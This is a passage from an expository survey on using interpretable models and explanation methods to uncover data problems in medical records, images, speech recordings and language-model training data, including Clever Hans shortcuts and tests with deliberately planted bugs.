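One possible response to the dip at 323 is to replace the mean with a better estimate of each missing value. MissForest uses random forests to predict each missing value from the patient's other features, and repeats the process until the predictions stabilize. Nearest-neighbor imputation fills in the average value from the most similar patients. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on medical data in which MissForest had the smallest errors, but the researchers who ran it had removed the values completely at random.

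In MIMIC-II, both methods filled in missing oxygen ratios with values that Chen and colleagues consider too low. The methods learn from measured ratios, and doctors mostly measured the ratio in patients they were worried about, so healthy patients were given ratios typical of sick ones. This lowered the predicted risk over the whole range of ratios from 0 to 800, while filling with the mean had distorted it only around 323. The error is also harder to see, because a curve that is too low everywhere has no dip. For urea, the two methods produced many small spikes in the curve.

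To show the damage, Chen and colleagues add a large constant to every imputed value before training, so that imputed and measured values never overlap. The model learns a separate curve for each group. The analyst then subtracts the constant and plots both curves on the original scale. For the oxygen ratio, the curve for patients with imputed values was far below the curve for those with measured values.

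This is good evidence that MissForest mixed two groups with different risks. It is weaker evidence that MissForest does more harm than mean imputation, because Chen and colleagues compared curves and did not count the patients each model misjudged. The advanced methods affect more patients, but each error may be smaller than at the bottom of the dip.

### Asthma and the effect of treatment

An odd curve can also come from correct records. In the mid-1990s, a project to predict death from pneumonia trained several kinds of model, including one that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others, though their risk would have been much higher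 without it.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected that, but the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see, such as a low risk for pregnant women who had received extra care. So they chose logistic regression for patients. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

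Caruana and colleagues returned to the question with an additive model that included ten pairs of features. On 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Its term for asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with either of the latter two had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

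The problem is the prediction target, which records who died after treatment, while a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without it. The usual checks on the data would not reveal this. The asthma entries are accurate, retraining produces the same pattern, and another explanation method would also find it. Learning the pattern improves held-out accuracy, because the test patients received the same care.

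Whether the model needs repair therefore depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under ordinary care. The same model could harm people with asthma if a hospital used it to send them home.

### Jumps at round numbers

Treatment rules can also create sudden drops or humps in a risk curve. Suppose the risk of death rises steadily with the level of some substance in the blood, and a treatment halves that risk. If doctors treat everyone above a level of 3.5 and nobody below it, the observed risk drops by half at 3.5. If they follow the rule loosely, the drop is gradual, and the curve has a hump that peaks near the threshold.

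Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for such marks in the pneumonia data and in three versions of the MIMIC database that span about three decades at one hospital. They found several:

| Feature | Shape of the risk curve | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure, pneumonia data | Sudden rise below 80 mmHg | A treatment protocol with a threshold at 80 |
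| Creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, in the newest MIMIC data | Highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then a sharp fall | Continuous dialysis, which becomes much more common at 3 and again at 6 |
| Sodium, all three MIMIC versions | Falls above 150 mEq/L; lower above 155 than at 145 | More fluid and electrolyte treatment above 150 |
| Age, all three MIMIC versions | Jump at 80 | Possibly different treatment of older patients |

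The evidence is strongest for sodium and creatinine, because MIMIC-IV records treatments as well as outcomes, and treatments increase at the levels where risk falls. The explanation for age is a guess. The jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother in later data, and so did a steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen, which Lengerich and colleagues attribute to better treatment and to doctors combining several measures.

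They automated the search with two tests. The first replaces a jump in a curve with a straight line and measures how much less likely the observed deaths become under the model. The second finds points where a curve changes from rising to falling. It leaves out changes from falling to rising because a dip in the middle usually marks the healthy range. They also retrained the model on 100 random resamples to see which details are stable, but they concede that some jumps may only reflect a shortage of patients in that part of the curve.

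A jump at a round number and a dip at a mean need different responses. The number 323.6 has no medical significance, so a dip there suggests that someone filled in missing values with the mean. Caruana advises analysts to beware of jumps at numbers like 80 or 150 because they more often come from people's decisions. The data behind such a jump can be correct, and the jump may reveal something useful. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from the care that now goes to those with very high levels. Only a prospective study could show this, because patients who receive a treatment also differ in other ways from those who do not.

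### Comparing the repairs

The simplest repair for missing values is to give them their own code and retrain, which Caruana recommends instead of imputation. In the oxygen case, a code such as −1 separates the 60% of patients with missing values from those with real values near 323, so the model can estimate a risk for each group. An analyst who has only the imputed data can usually identify the missing values, because more than half of the rows contain exactly the same number.

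Adding a separate code for missing values would not fix the heart-rate problem, because the dataset already used zero as that code. No living patient has a heart rate of zero, so missing values were already distinguishable from real ones. The model's error was in the range from 38 to 125, and a new code would add no examples there.

Chen and colleagues repaired the curve without retraining the model, by lowering the flat stretch to about the level of the patients coded as zero. No patient in the dataset has a heart rate in that range, so the edit changes none of their predictions, and no test on the existing data can confirm it. It corrects the predictions for future patients if the people coded as zero really did have normal heart rates. The best repair would be to collect the true heart rates, but that is rarely possible years later.

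Editing the curve fails for the oxygen ratio because two groups with different risks share a point on it. If an analyst raises the dip to the level of its neighbors, the risk estimate becomes correct for the few patients with real values near 323 but too high for the 60% with no measurement. If the analyst leaves the dip alone, the estimate is correct for the patients with no measurement but too low for those with real values near 323. Any value in between is wrong for both groups.

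A developer can easily set the asthma term to zero, which treats asthma as irrelevant, or make it positive. But the records do not show how many of these patients would have died without intensive care, so a doctor has to judge what the new value should be. Either change would probably lower held-out accuracy, because the test patients have the original pattern. Caruana warns against deleting the suspicious column before training, because related columns, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, could then absorb part of the effect and make it harder to recognize. He recommends training on all the columns and editing the model afterwards.

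A third repair builds the gaps into the model. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, add two kinds of term to an additive model:

score = constant + one curve per feature + a fixed amount for each missing feature + adjustments to the other curves when a feature is missing

The adjustments let the model rely more on breathing rate, for example, when the oxygen ratio is missing. The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of features. The 46 features in the pneumonia data would produce 46 curves, 46 fixed amounts and 2,070 adjustments. The method therefore penalizes every nonzero term, and fewer than 40 coefficients were enough to match additive models that used multiple imputation.

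McTavish and colleagues also prove that perfect imputation, which fills every gap with its true value, can lose information. In their example, the best prediction from the complete features is wrong with probability k₁, while predicting the outcome from whether one feature is missing is wrong with a smaller probability k₂. A model given the true values can therefore reach an accuracy of at most 1 − k₁, while a model that uses the gaps can reach at least 1 − k₂. With k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.1, the first model can reach at most 80% and the second at least 90%. The example requires gaps that depend on the outcome. That dependence can be legitimate if doctors skip a test because a patient looks well, but it is leakage if staff complete the record after the outcome is known.

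In experiments where values were deleted in a way that depended on the outcome, the method was much more accurate than imputation. On four real datasets without added gaps, it did about as well as the alternatives. It is still preferable on such data because a reader can see how the model treats a missing value.

| Repair | Heart rate | Oxygen ratio | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate code for gaps | No effect; zero is already a code | Separates the two groups | Not applicable |
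| Editing the curve | Works if the missing heart rates were normal | Fails | Depends on a doctor's estimate |
| Missingness terms | No help in the empty range | Separates the groups and adjusts other curves | Not applicable |
| MissForest or nearest neighbors | Unreliable; every recorded value is abnormal | Spreads the error over a wide range | Not applicable |

Separate codes and missingness terms both depend on who gets measured. If a hospital starts measuring the oxygen ratio in everyone, healthy patients will no longer have the code for a missing value. The model will score them using a curve learned from patients whose doctors were worried enough to order the test. McTavish and colleagues warn that models relying on missing values are especially vulnerable to such changes, particularly in medicine.

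### Missed problems and harmless oddities

These cases prove that a shape function can help people find a real fault that accuracy did not reveal, but they don't show how often it will. Caruana said in his 2022 talk that his group finds such problems every time it applies these models to a new dataset, but he didn't say how many curves the group examined or how many oddities turned out to mean nothing. The cases are also not fully independent, because Caruana co-wrote all three studies that report them and all three use the same pneumonia data.

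Some problems went unnoticed for a time. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the rule-based system of the 1990s revealed the asthma pattern but not similar ones for chest pain and heart disease, which appeared only in the later additive model. The researchers did not notice the small heart-rate spike in MIMIC-II until their program flagged it. To study how often other people would notice such a spike, researchers have planted ages filled in with the mean.

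Other oddities have no confirmed explanation. In the 2015 pneumonia model, risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86, and fell above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might come from changes in activity or insurance after retirement at about 65, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They say the second jump could also be an artifact of the model, and that the fall above 100 is probably due to overfitting, because very few patients were that old. Correlation with other features is another possible cause they give for such details. The pattern a model shows can also depend on the type of additive model used. On data about criminal reoffending, one version shows risk rising strongly with length of stay, while another with similar accuracy shows no effect.

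A large model can have too many terms for anyone to inspect. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so they examined the six most important terms for each of three patients and looked closely only at the curve for age. Any of the other curves could have had a dip like the one at 323.

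## Cases from images, speech and language-model training data

Doctors could check the risk curves in the hospital cases because each curve belonged to a feature with a known meaning. Images, recordings and text don't come with such features, so people looking for data problems in them use heat maps or features extracted by another network. Sometimes their only clue is a score that seems too good.

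### The photographer's tag on the horse pictures

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, became famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic. In 1907 it emerged that he was reading the questioner's body language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, he could not answer when he could not see the person's face. Researchers have named models that use shortcuts after him.

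The best-known machine example also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarizes small patches of a picture and passes the summary to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. Their scores are in average precision, which is 100% if a model ranks every picture of a class above all other pictures.

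| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Cat | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Cow | 47.6% | 61.1% |
| Dog | 42.3% | 76.2% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

A neural network and a Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at finding horses in pictures. The researchers then made heat maps for both models with layer-wise relevance propagation. The network's maps were bright on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps were often brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag from the same online photo collection. The benchmark had been in use for years, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags.

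A heat map is only a description, so the researchers also tested the classifiers on edited pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output.

The tag inflated the accuracy because it also appeared in the test pictures. It cannot explain the whole score, though, since four-fifths of the horse pictures did not have it. Many of those came from show-jumping events, and the classifier relied on the hurdles. It similarly recognized boats by the water under them, and labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

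The scores contained a hint of the problem, since the Fisher vector classifier did at least 20 percentage points better on horses than on any other four-legged animal in the table. But it did equally well on cars and trains, and no one would have known from a high score to look in the corner of the picture.

### Sorting heat maps by computer

Few people have the patience to inspect thousands of heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. It works in four steps:

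1. Compute a heat map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 × 20 squares.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Find groups of maps that have many links with one another and few with the rest.

The last step uses a matrix L = D − W. W contains the strength of the link between each pair of maps, and D contains the total strength of each map's links. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. Suppose there are four maps, with a link of strength 1 between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still indicates two groups. (SpRAy uses a rescaled version of L, which allows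 comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horse pictures into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags on upright pictures and tags on wide pictures. Sorting the photographs themselves did not isolate the tagged ones, because the tag covers very few pixels.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting its heat maps by eye. The network takes square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty strips beside each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes the strips were mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat plain strips as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers tried five other ways of making the pictures square, including mirroring, cropping and filling the strips with random noise. All five lowered the network's score for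 "aeroplane", and noise lowered it most.

The photographs were sound in this case, but the researchers introduced the cue when they prepared them. This is another case of inflated accuracy, though the inflation was probably small because the network relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves.

A shortcut that affects nearly all pictures of a class may not form a separate group. The Fisher vector classifier relied on empty sky to recognize aeroplanes, but this hardly showed in the eigenvalues, and the researchers noticed it only when they plotted the maps. The method also compares maps square by square, which is probably why it split the horse tags into two groups. A tag that appeared in a different place in every picture might form no group at all.

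### Removing an artifact from a model

A person can compare the eigenvalues of all 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, but ImageNet has far too many classes for that. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to rank the classes automatically. Their score compares the spread between groups of heat maps with the spread within them, averaged over several ways of grouping. A person can then start with the classes whose groups are most sharply separated.

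The simplest fix for an artifact is to delete the affected pictures and retrain the model. But this also discards any valid information they contain, and retraining a large model is expensive. Anders and colleagues propose two alternatives.

The first fix is to add the artifact to pictures of other classes and continue training. If the tag is as common on cars as on horses, it no longer helps the model tell them apart. The researchers prefer this to erasing the artifact because an opaque watermark has destroyed the pixels underneath.

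The second needs no further training. Let x be the list of numbers that represents a picture at some layer of the network. A simple classifier learns to separate pictures with the artifact from pictures without it, which gives a direction v of length 1. With z as the average of the pictures without the artifact, an extra step in the network replaces x with

x − [v · (x − z)] v

For example, if v = (1, 0), z = (1, 3) and x = (7, 2), the corrected value is (1, 2). The correction sets the coordinate that encodes the artifact to its normal value and leaves the other unchanged. This works only if the network encodes nothing useful in the direction v. If it used the same direction for watermarks and grass, the correction would remove both.

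Anders and colleagues applied the methods to ImageNet, to a collection of faces and to pictures of skin lesions, and report that this significantly reduced the models' reliance on artifacts. They acknowledge that deciding whether a cue is an artifact often takes expert knowledge. Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to whether a correction has worked, because a model that stops using an artifact loses an advantage on every test picture that still contains it.

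### Models trained without labels

Many developers now add a small classifier of their own to a foundation model instead of training an image model from scratch. Someone else has trained the foundation model on a huge collection without labels for any particular task. Every classifier built this way can inherit the foundation model's shortcuts.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined this risk with chest X-rays. They imitated researchers early in the COVID-19 pandemic, who combined collections because they had few images of patients with the disease. One collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), dated from 1992 to 2015, so it contained no COVID cases. The other, from GitHub, contained patients with and without COVID. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for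 medical images.

The model's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH picture correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub pictures was 75.2%, and it gave a false alarm for 40% of the GitHub patients without COVID. The test set had 45 healthy NIH pictures and 25 from GitHub, so the model gave false alarms on 10 of those 25 GitHub pictures and on none of the NIH ones. This hidden group error affects the more important group, because the mixed GitHub pictures are closer to what a hospital would see.

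To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues explained why PubMedCLIP represented two pictures as similar. The similarity is a sum of products, with one product for each number in the representation:

similarity = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

Their method, BiLRP, traces each Φₖ back to regions of the two pictures and so credits pairs of regions, one from each picture. In pairs of COVID patients, the credit went to text printed on both X-rays. This analysis did not require labels or knowledge of where the pictures came from. The researchers infer that the text also caused the false alarms. This is plausible, but they tested their repair on photographs of trucks instead of X-rays.

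The truck pictures came from ImageNet, and the foundation model was CLIP, a general-purpose relative of PubMedCLIP. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of both. When the researchers pasted the logo onto every test picture, so that it no longer indicated the class, accuracy fell. They then repaired CLIP by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text.

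The researchers found a different fault in models that inspect factory products for defects. One of these, D2Neighbors, measures how far a picture is from the nearest pictures of defect-free products. Heat maps explaining its output highlighted the real defects but also some of the background. When the researchers broke the explanation down by spatial frequency, they found that most of the background's contribution came from fine-grained noise. The program that shrank the pictures had used a crude method. When they simulated an upgrade to a smoother one, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%.

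Reducing the noise in pictures can make a model miss defects. Suppose noise adds 10 to every picture's score, a defect adds 5, and the alarm threshold is 12. A defective product scores 15 and sets off the alarm. If smoother resizing reduces the noise to 3, the same product scores 8 and passes. The repair was to blur every picture before it reached the model.

| Model | Change to the test pictures | Original model, before and after the change | Repaired model, before and after the change |
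|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | Logo on every picture | 85.0%, 80.5% | 85.2%, 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, products | Smoother resizing | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| PatchCore, products | Smoother resizing | 0.92, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.96 |

*(Accuracy for trucks; for products, the F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.)*

On unaltered pictures, CLIP scored 85.0% with the fault and 85.2% without it, so the logo had not inflated its accuracy. D2Neighbors shows nearly the same pattern, although the noise slightly lowered its score. The noise lowered the score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, by 0.05.

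Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning methods more than the data. CLIP learns by matching pictures to captions, and printed text helps with that. Two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself and lost almost no accuracy when the logo was in every picture. But they relied on people in pictures of fish. When the test contained only fish pictures with people in them, Barlow Twins' accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. The researchers trace this to training on cropped pictures, where a person in the center is enough to match two crops.

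CLIP learned from captioned pictures and the other two from pictures alone, so the comparison cannot cleanly separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. In practice, a developer who removes every logo from the truck pictures will still have a foundation model that responds to text.

The paper claims to be the first to show such effects in models trained without labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them, at least in some cases, in every anomaly detector it studied. Combining several detectors reduced the problem because each had its own shortcuts.

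### An audit of medical scans

In *Insights into Data through Model Behaviour*, Wong, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) trained models purely to inspect the data. They built one model for each of two public collections of CT scans, one collection for predicting the progress of lung scarring and the other for detecting COVID-19. They then used the explanation method GSInquire to find which parts of the scans determined the predictions.

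The models were relying on four things that have nothing to do with lungs. The first was the range of values in a scan, which had become a cue because some scans had incorrect calibration metadata, the settings that convert stored numbers into a standard scale of density. The other three were padding added when the collection was prepared, circular artifacts in the images, and the table the patient was lying on. Wong and colleagues removed the incorrect calibration data and the tables, and treated the padding and circles as artifacts to suppress.

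Models trained on the cleaned data reportedly performed significantly better. The lung-scarring model beat the winning entries in a public competition on the same data, and the COVID-19 models exceeded 98% accuracy. If the cleaning caused the improvement, the faults had been lowering accuracy. This resembles cases where a data problem that had left accuracy unchanged begins to lower it, as when irrelevant features become numerous enough to hurt a model. Wrong calibration could easily lower accuracy because it gives the same tissue different values in different scans.

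However, the paper does not compare the same model trained on the data before and after cleaning. The first models were simple prototypes and the final ones had architectures designed for the task, so some or all of the gain may have come from the design. The evidence that the explanations exposed real faults in the data is stronger, since anyone can check a scan's metadata or see the table in the picture.

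### Alzheimer's disease in silent recordings

In the best-documented speech case, the accuracy score itself was a sign of a problem in the data. The Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease, contains recordings of people with and without the disease describing a drawing of a kitchen scene. By 2024, 543 papers had cited it. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a speech model on these recordings and got 97.2% accuracy. The same method reached only about 80% on Mandarin recordings of the same task, and on two sets of Pitt recordings that other researchers had already cleaned of noise.

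The researchers looked for the cause by changing the audio they gave the model. They trained it on the participants' voices and tested it on the interviewers' voices, which should contain no information about a participant's health. It was still right 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. They then joined the silent parts of each recording and trained a model on these alone. Finally, they removed steady background noise, evened out the volume and repeated the tests.

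| Recordings | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, everything | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Pitt, participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Pitt, silence | 98.9% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, everything | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Mandarin, silence | 57.3% | 58.8% |

The model did better with silence than with speech. Background noise evidently differed between the two groups of participants, probably because of where or how they were recorded. The Mandarin rows, which serve as a control, show that removing noise does little harm to the information in the speech, so the fall from 97.2% to 82.0% is a fair estimate of how much the noise had inflated accuracy.

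Liu and colleagues did not use a feature attribution or a heat map. They compared one dataset with others and then removed parts of the input. An attribution over time might have pointed to the pauses, but pauses are also a plausible symptom of dementia, and a reader could have taken the result for a medical finding. (For a controlled test of explanations of sound, other researchers have added coughs to recordings of emotional speech.)

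### Votes that teach a language model

Language models learn from collections of text that nobody can read in full. One way to audit them is with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a long list of numbers representing a text into features that a person can read. In the usual form, it computes

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here x is the original list, a is the list of features, and σ is a function that sets most features to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that x̂ is as close as possible to x while only a few features are active. Because only a few features can describe each text, many features each come to represent one recognizable idea, such as "mentions dogs". Another language model then labels each feature using examples that activate it.

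Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used this method on seven datasets of human preferences. Each example in such a dataset has a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer that someone preferred. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences and then guides the training of a chatbot. The researchers trained a small autoencoder for each dataset on the difference between the two answers. It had 32 features, with about four active for each pair. They then estimated the effect of each feature z on the vote:

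probability that the first answer wins = σ(α + βz + γ × difference in length)

In this formula, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula includes a length term because voters often prefer longer answers, and without the term this preference could make other features look important.

The largest effect in the data from LMArena, a website where visitors vote on chatbot answers, was a dislike of refusals. An answer that refused the request was 31 percentage points less likely to win. The researchers read examples with high values of the refusal feature and found answers that correctly refused a toxic request, while the competing answer often contained unsafe material. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

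To repair the data, the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 examples where the feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

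Movva and colleagues checked their features in several ways:

- The features together gave 67% of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model achieved, averaged over the datasets.
- In a dataset where annotators had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones.
- Three outside researchers rated all 47 of the features that significantly predicted votes as interpretable, and 41 as helpful.

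These checks support the method in general. The best evidence for the refusal finding is the repair, because it changed safety and little else. The paper also cites another group that used a different method on the same data and found that many votes conflicted with safety.

Whether the votes are a data problem depends on what they are used for. Like the asthma entries in the pneumonia data, they are accurate records. They show what visitors preferred, and reversing them replaces the visitors' judgment with the developer's. For a developer who wants a safe chatbot, the votes inflate the reward model's accuracy, because its predictions on held-out votes are counted as correct when they match a preference that it should not pass on to the chatbot.

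In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators were 34 percentage points less likely to prefer answers that emphasized environmental sustainability. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A reader could easily mistake the result for hostility to environmentalism, although 75% of the annotators described their politics as center or left. A reward model could still learn from this data to penalize the subject where it is relevant.

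### A stray phrase in training examples

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a much larger autoencoder with about 61,500 labelled features, attached to the language model Llama 3.3 70B. That model only reads the texts, so it can audit data meant for any other model. To compare two datasets, they subtract the share of texts with a feature in one from the share in the other. To find odd patterns within a dataset, they look for features that occur together more often than chance would predict:

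association = ln[p(i and j) / (p(i) p(j))] ÷ −ln p(i and j)

The association score is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always occur together. If two features each appear in 1% of texts, and half of the texts with one also have the other, the score is 0.74. The researchers ignore pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because these are expected to occur together. In a trial, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, and the method recovered the combinations. A language model that searched the same texts directly found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

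Researchers examined 10,000 of the examples used to train the chatbot Tulu 3. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers. This was because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the examples.

A model may not learn an odd pattern in its training data, so Jiang and colleagues tested Tulu 3 on new prompts that varied the suspected triggers. Tulu 3 used the phrase mainly when a problem had several parts and involved a character, including in some programming questions with those traits. The comparison model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, never used it.

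The researchers did not measure accuracy or retrain Tulu 3 without the phrase. The phrase probably did not affect accuracy, since a polite sentence does not make an answer right or wrong. The case matters mainly as evidence that a model can pick up an accidental pattern and extend it to other kinds of question.

This kind of audit can find only what the autoencoder has features for. Jiang and colleagues started with 65,536 features, but about 4,000 of them had no labels. They suggest this may be because the company that released the autoencoder had removed many features related to harmful content. An auditor who used it to search for dangerous text might therefore miss it.

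## Tests with deliberately planted data problems

Researchers can measure how reliably explanations reveal data problems by planting a problem themselves. They train some models on data with a known defect and others on the same data without it. They then count the misses, where a faulty model's explanation looks normal, and the false alarms, where a sound model's explanation looks faulty. These two error rates determine how much an odd explanation should raise the odds of a data problem. Case reports cannot supply the rates because they describe only problems that someone found, and leave out both the problems that went unnoticed and the times an odd explanation led someone to search through sound data.

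A planted defect is a fair test of an explanation method only if the model has learned the defect. If a network does not use a watermark, an explanation that assigns the watermark no importance is correct.

### Backgrounds, wrong labels and damaged models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model itself, or the inputs the finished model receives. They planted four bugs and compared about 15 attribution methods for images.

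| Class of bug | Planted example | Did the heat maps expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every bird on a sky, every dog in a bamboo forest | Yes, with most methods |
| Training data | 10% of labels flipped | No |
| Model | Trained weights replaced by random ones | Not with several methods |
| Inputs in use | Pictures of clothing given to models trained on other things | Not by eye |

The background test used a network trained to tell birds from dogs, with the birds shown against sky and the dogs against bamboo. The network labelled empty skies as birds and empty forests as dogs 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared the network's heat maps with an ideal map that marks only the background. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen explanation methods scored between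 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of the SmoothGrad method scored below 0.08.

All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient target, which weighted the ideal map by the method's own heat map for the empty background. A method that only traced edges could also score well on this target, because the background has the same edges with or without an animal in front of it. The scores cover only the faulty model, so they measure misses but not false alarms.

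Flipping 10% of the training labels lowered test accuracy from 94% to 88%. The researchers made heat maps of the same training picture for two networks, one trained with the picture's correct label and one with the wrong label. The two heat maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 with every explanation method. They can be this similar because a heat map marks the pixels that influence the output, and in a picture of a dog these can be the dog's pixels whichever label the network has learned.

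The researchers damaged a trained network by replacing its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. Several methods, including Guided Backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, kept producing nearly the same heat maps, so they cannot reveal a data problem that affects only the layers near the output.

The last test compared explanations for two models' predictions on the same pictures of clothing. One model was trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. With the simplest method, the gradient, the two models' heat maps had a similarity of 0.70, although the correlation between their pixel rankings was almost zero. Both maps probably followed the outline of the garment, which would make the digit model look sensible even though it is unsuitable for clothing.

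Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
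| Trained on misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels, the damaged model, and the model that had to classify unfamiliar breeds mainly because their predictions were wrong. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most said the heat map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but ratings of this model varied widely, and some participants still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound model's.

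Participants were least decisive about a shortcut, the kind of bug that accuracy is least likely to reveal. The researchers caution that participants may have relied on the model's predictions because they could recognize dog breeds themselves. It is unclear what people would do in a field they know nothing about.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The background test shows whether a heat map marks something the researchers already know about. An engineer who receives a finished model usually doesn't know what the heat map should reveal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The pictures were hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of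 ten dog breeds. Each cue appeared with only one class.

To check that a model relied on a cue, they took pictures without the cue that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many the model then moved to the cue's class. They called a model faulty if this share was above 0.85, and clean if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then compared explanations in four ways:

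| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection (K-SSD) | Faulty model's explanation of a picture with the cue, and an ideal explanation that marks only the cue | The method finds a cue the user knows about |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Faulty and clean models' explanations of a picture without the cue | The user gets no warning |
| False alarm (FAM) | Clean and faulty models' explanations of a picture with the cue | The clean model looks faulty |
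| False alarm against the ideal (FAM-GT) | Clean model's explanation of a picture with the cue, and the ideal explanation | The clean model seems to rely on the cue |

For heat maps, all four are SSIM scores. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are some of the results for the hand X-rays:

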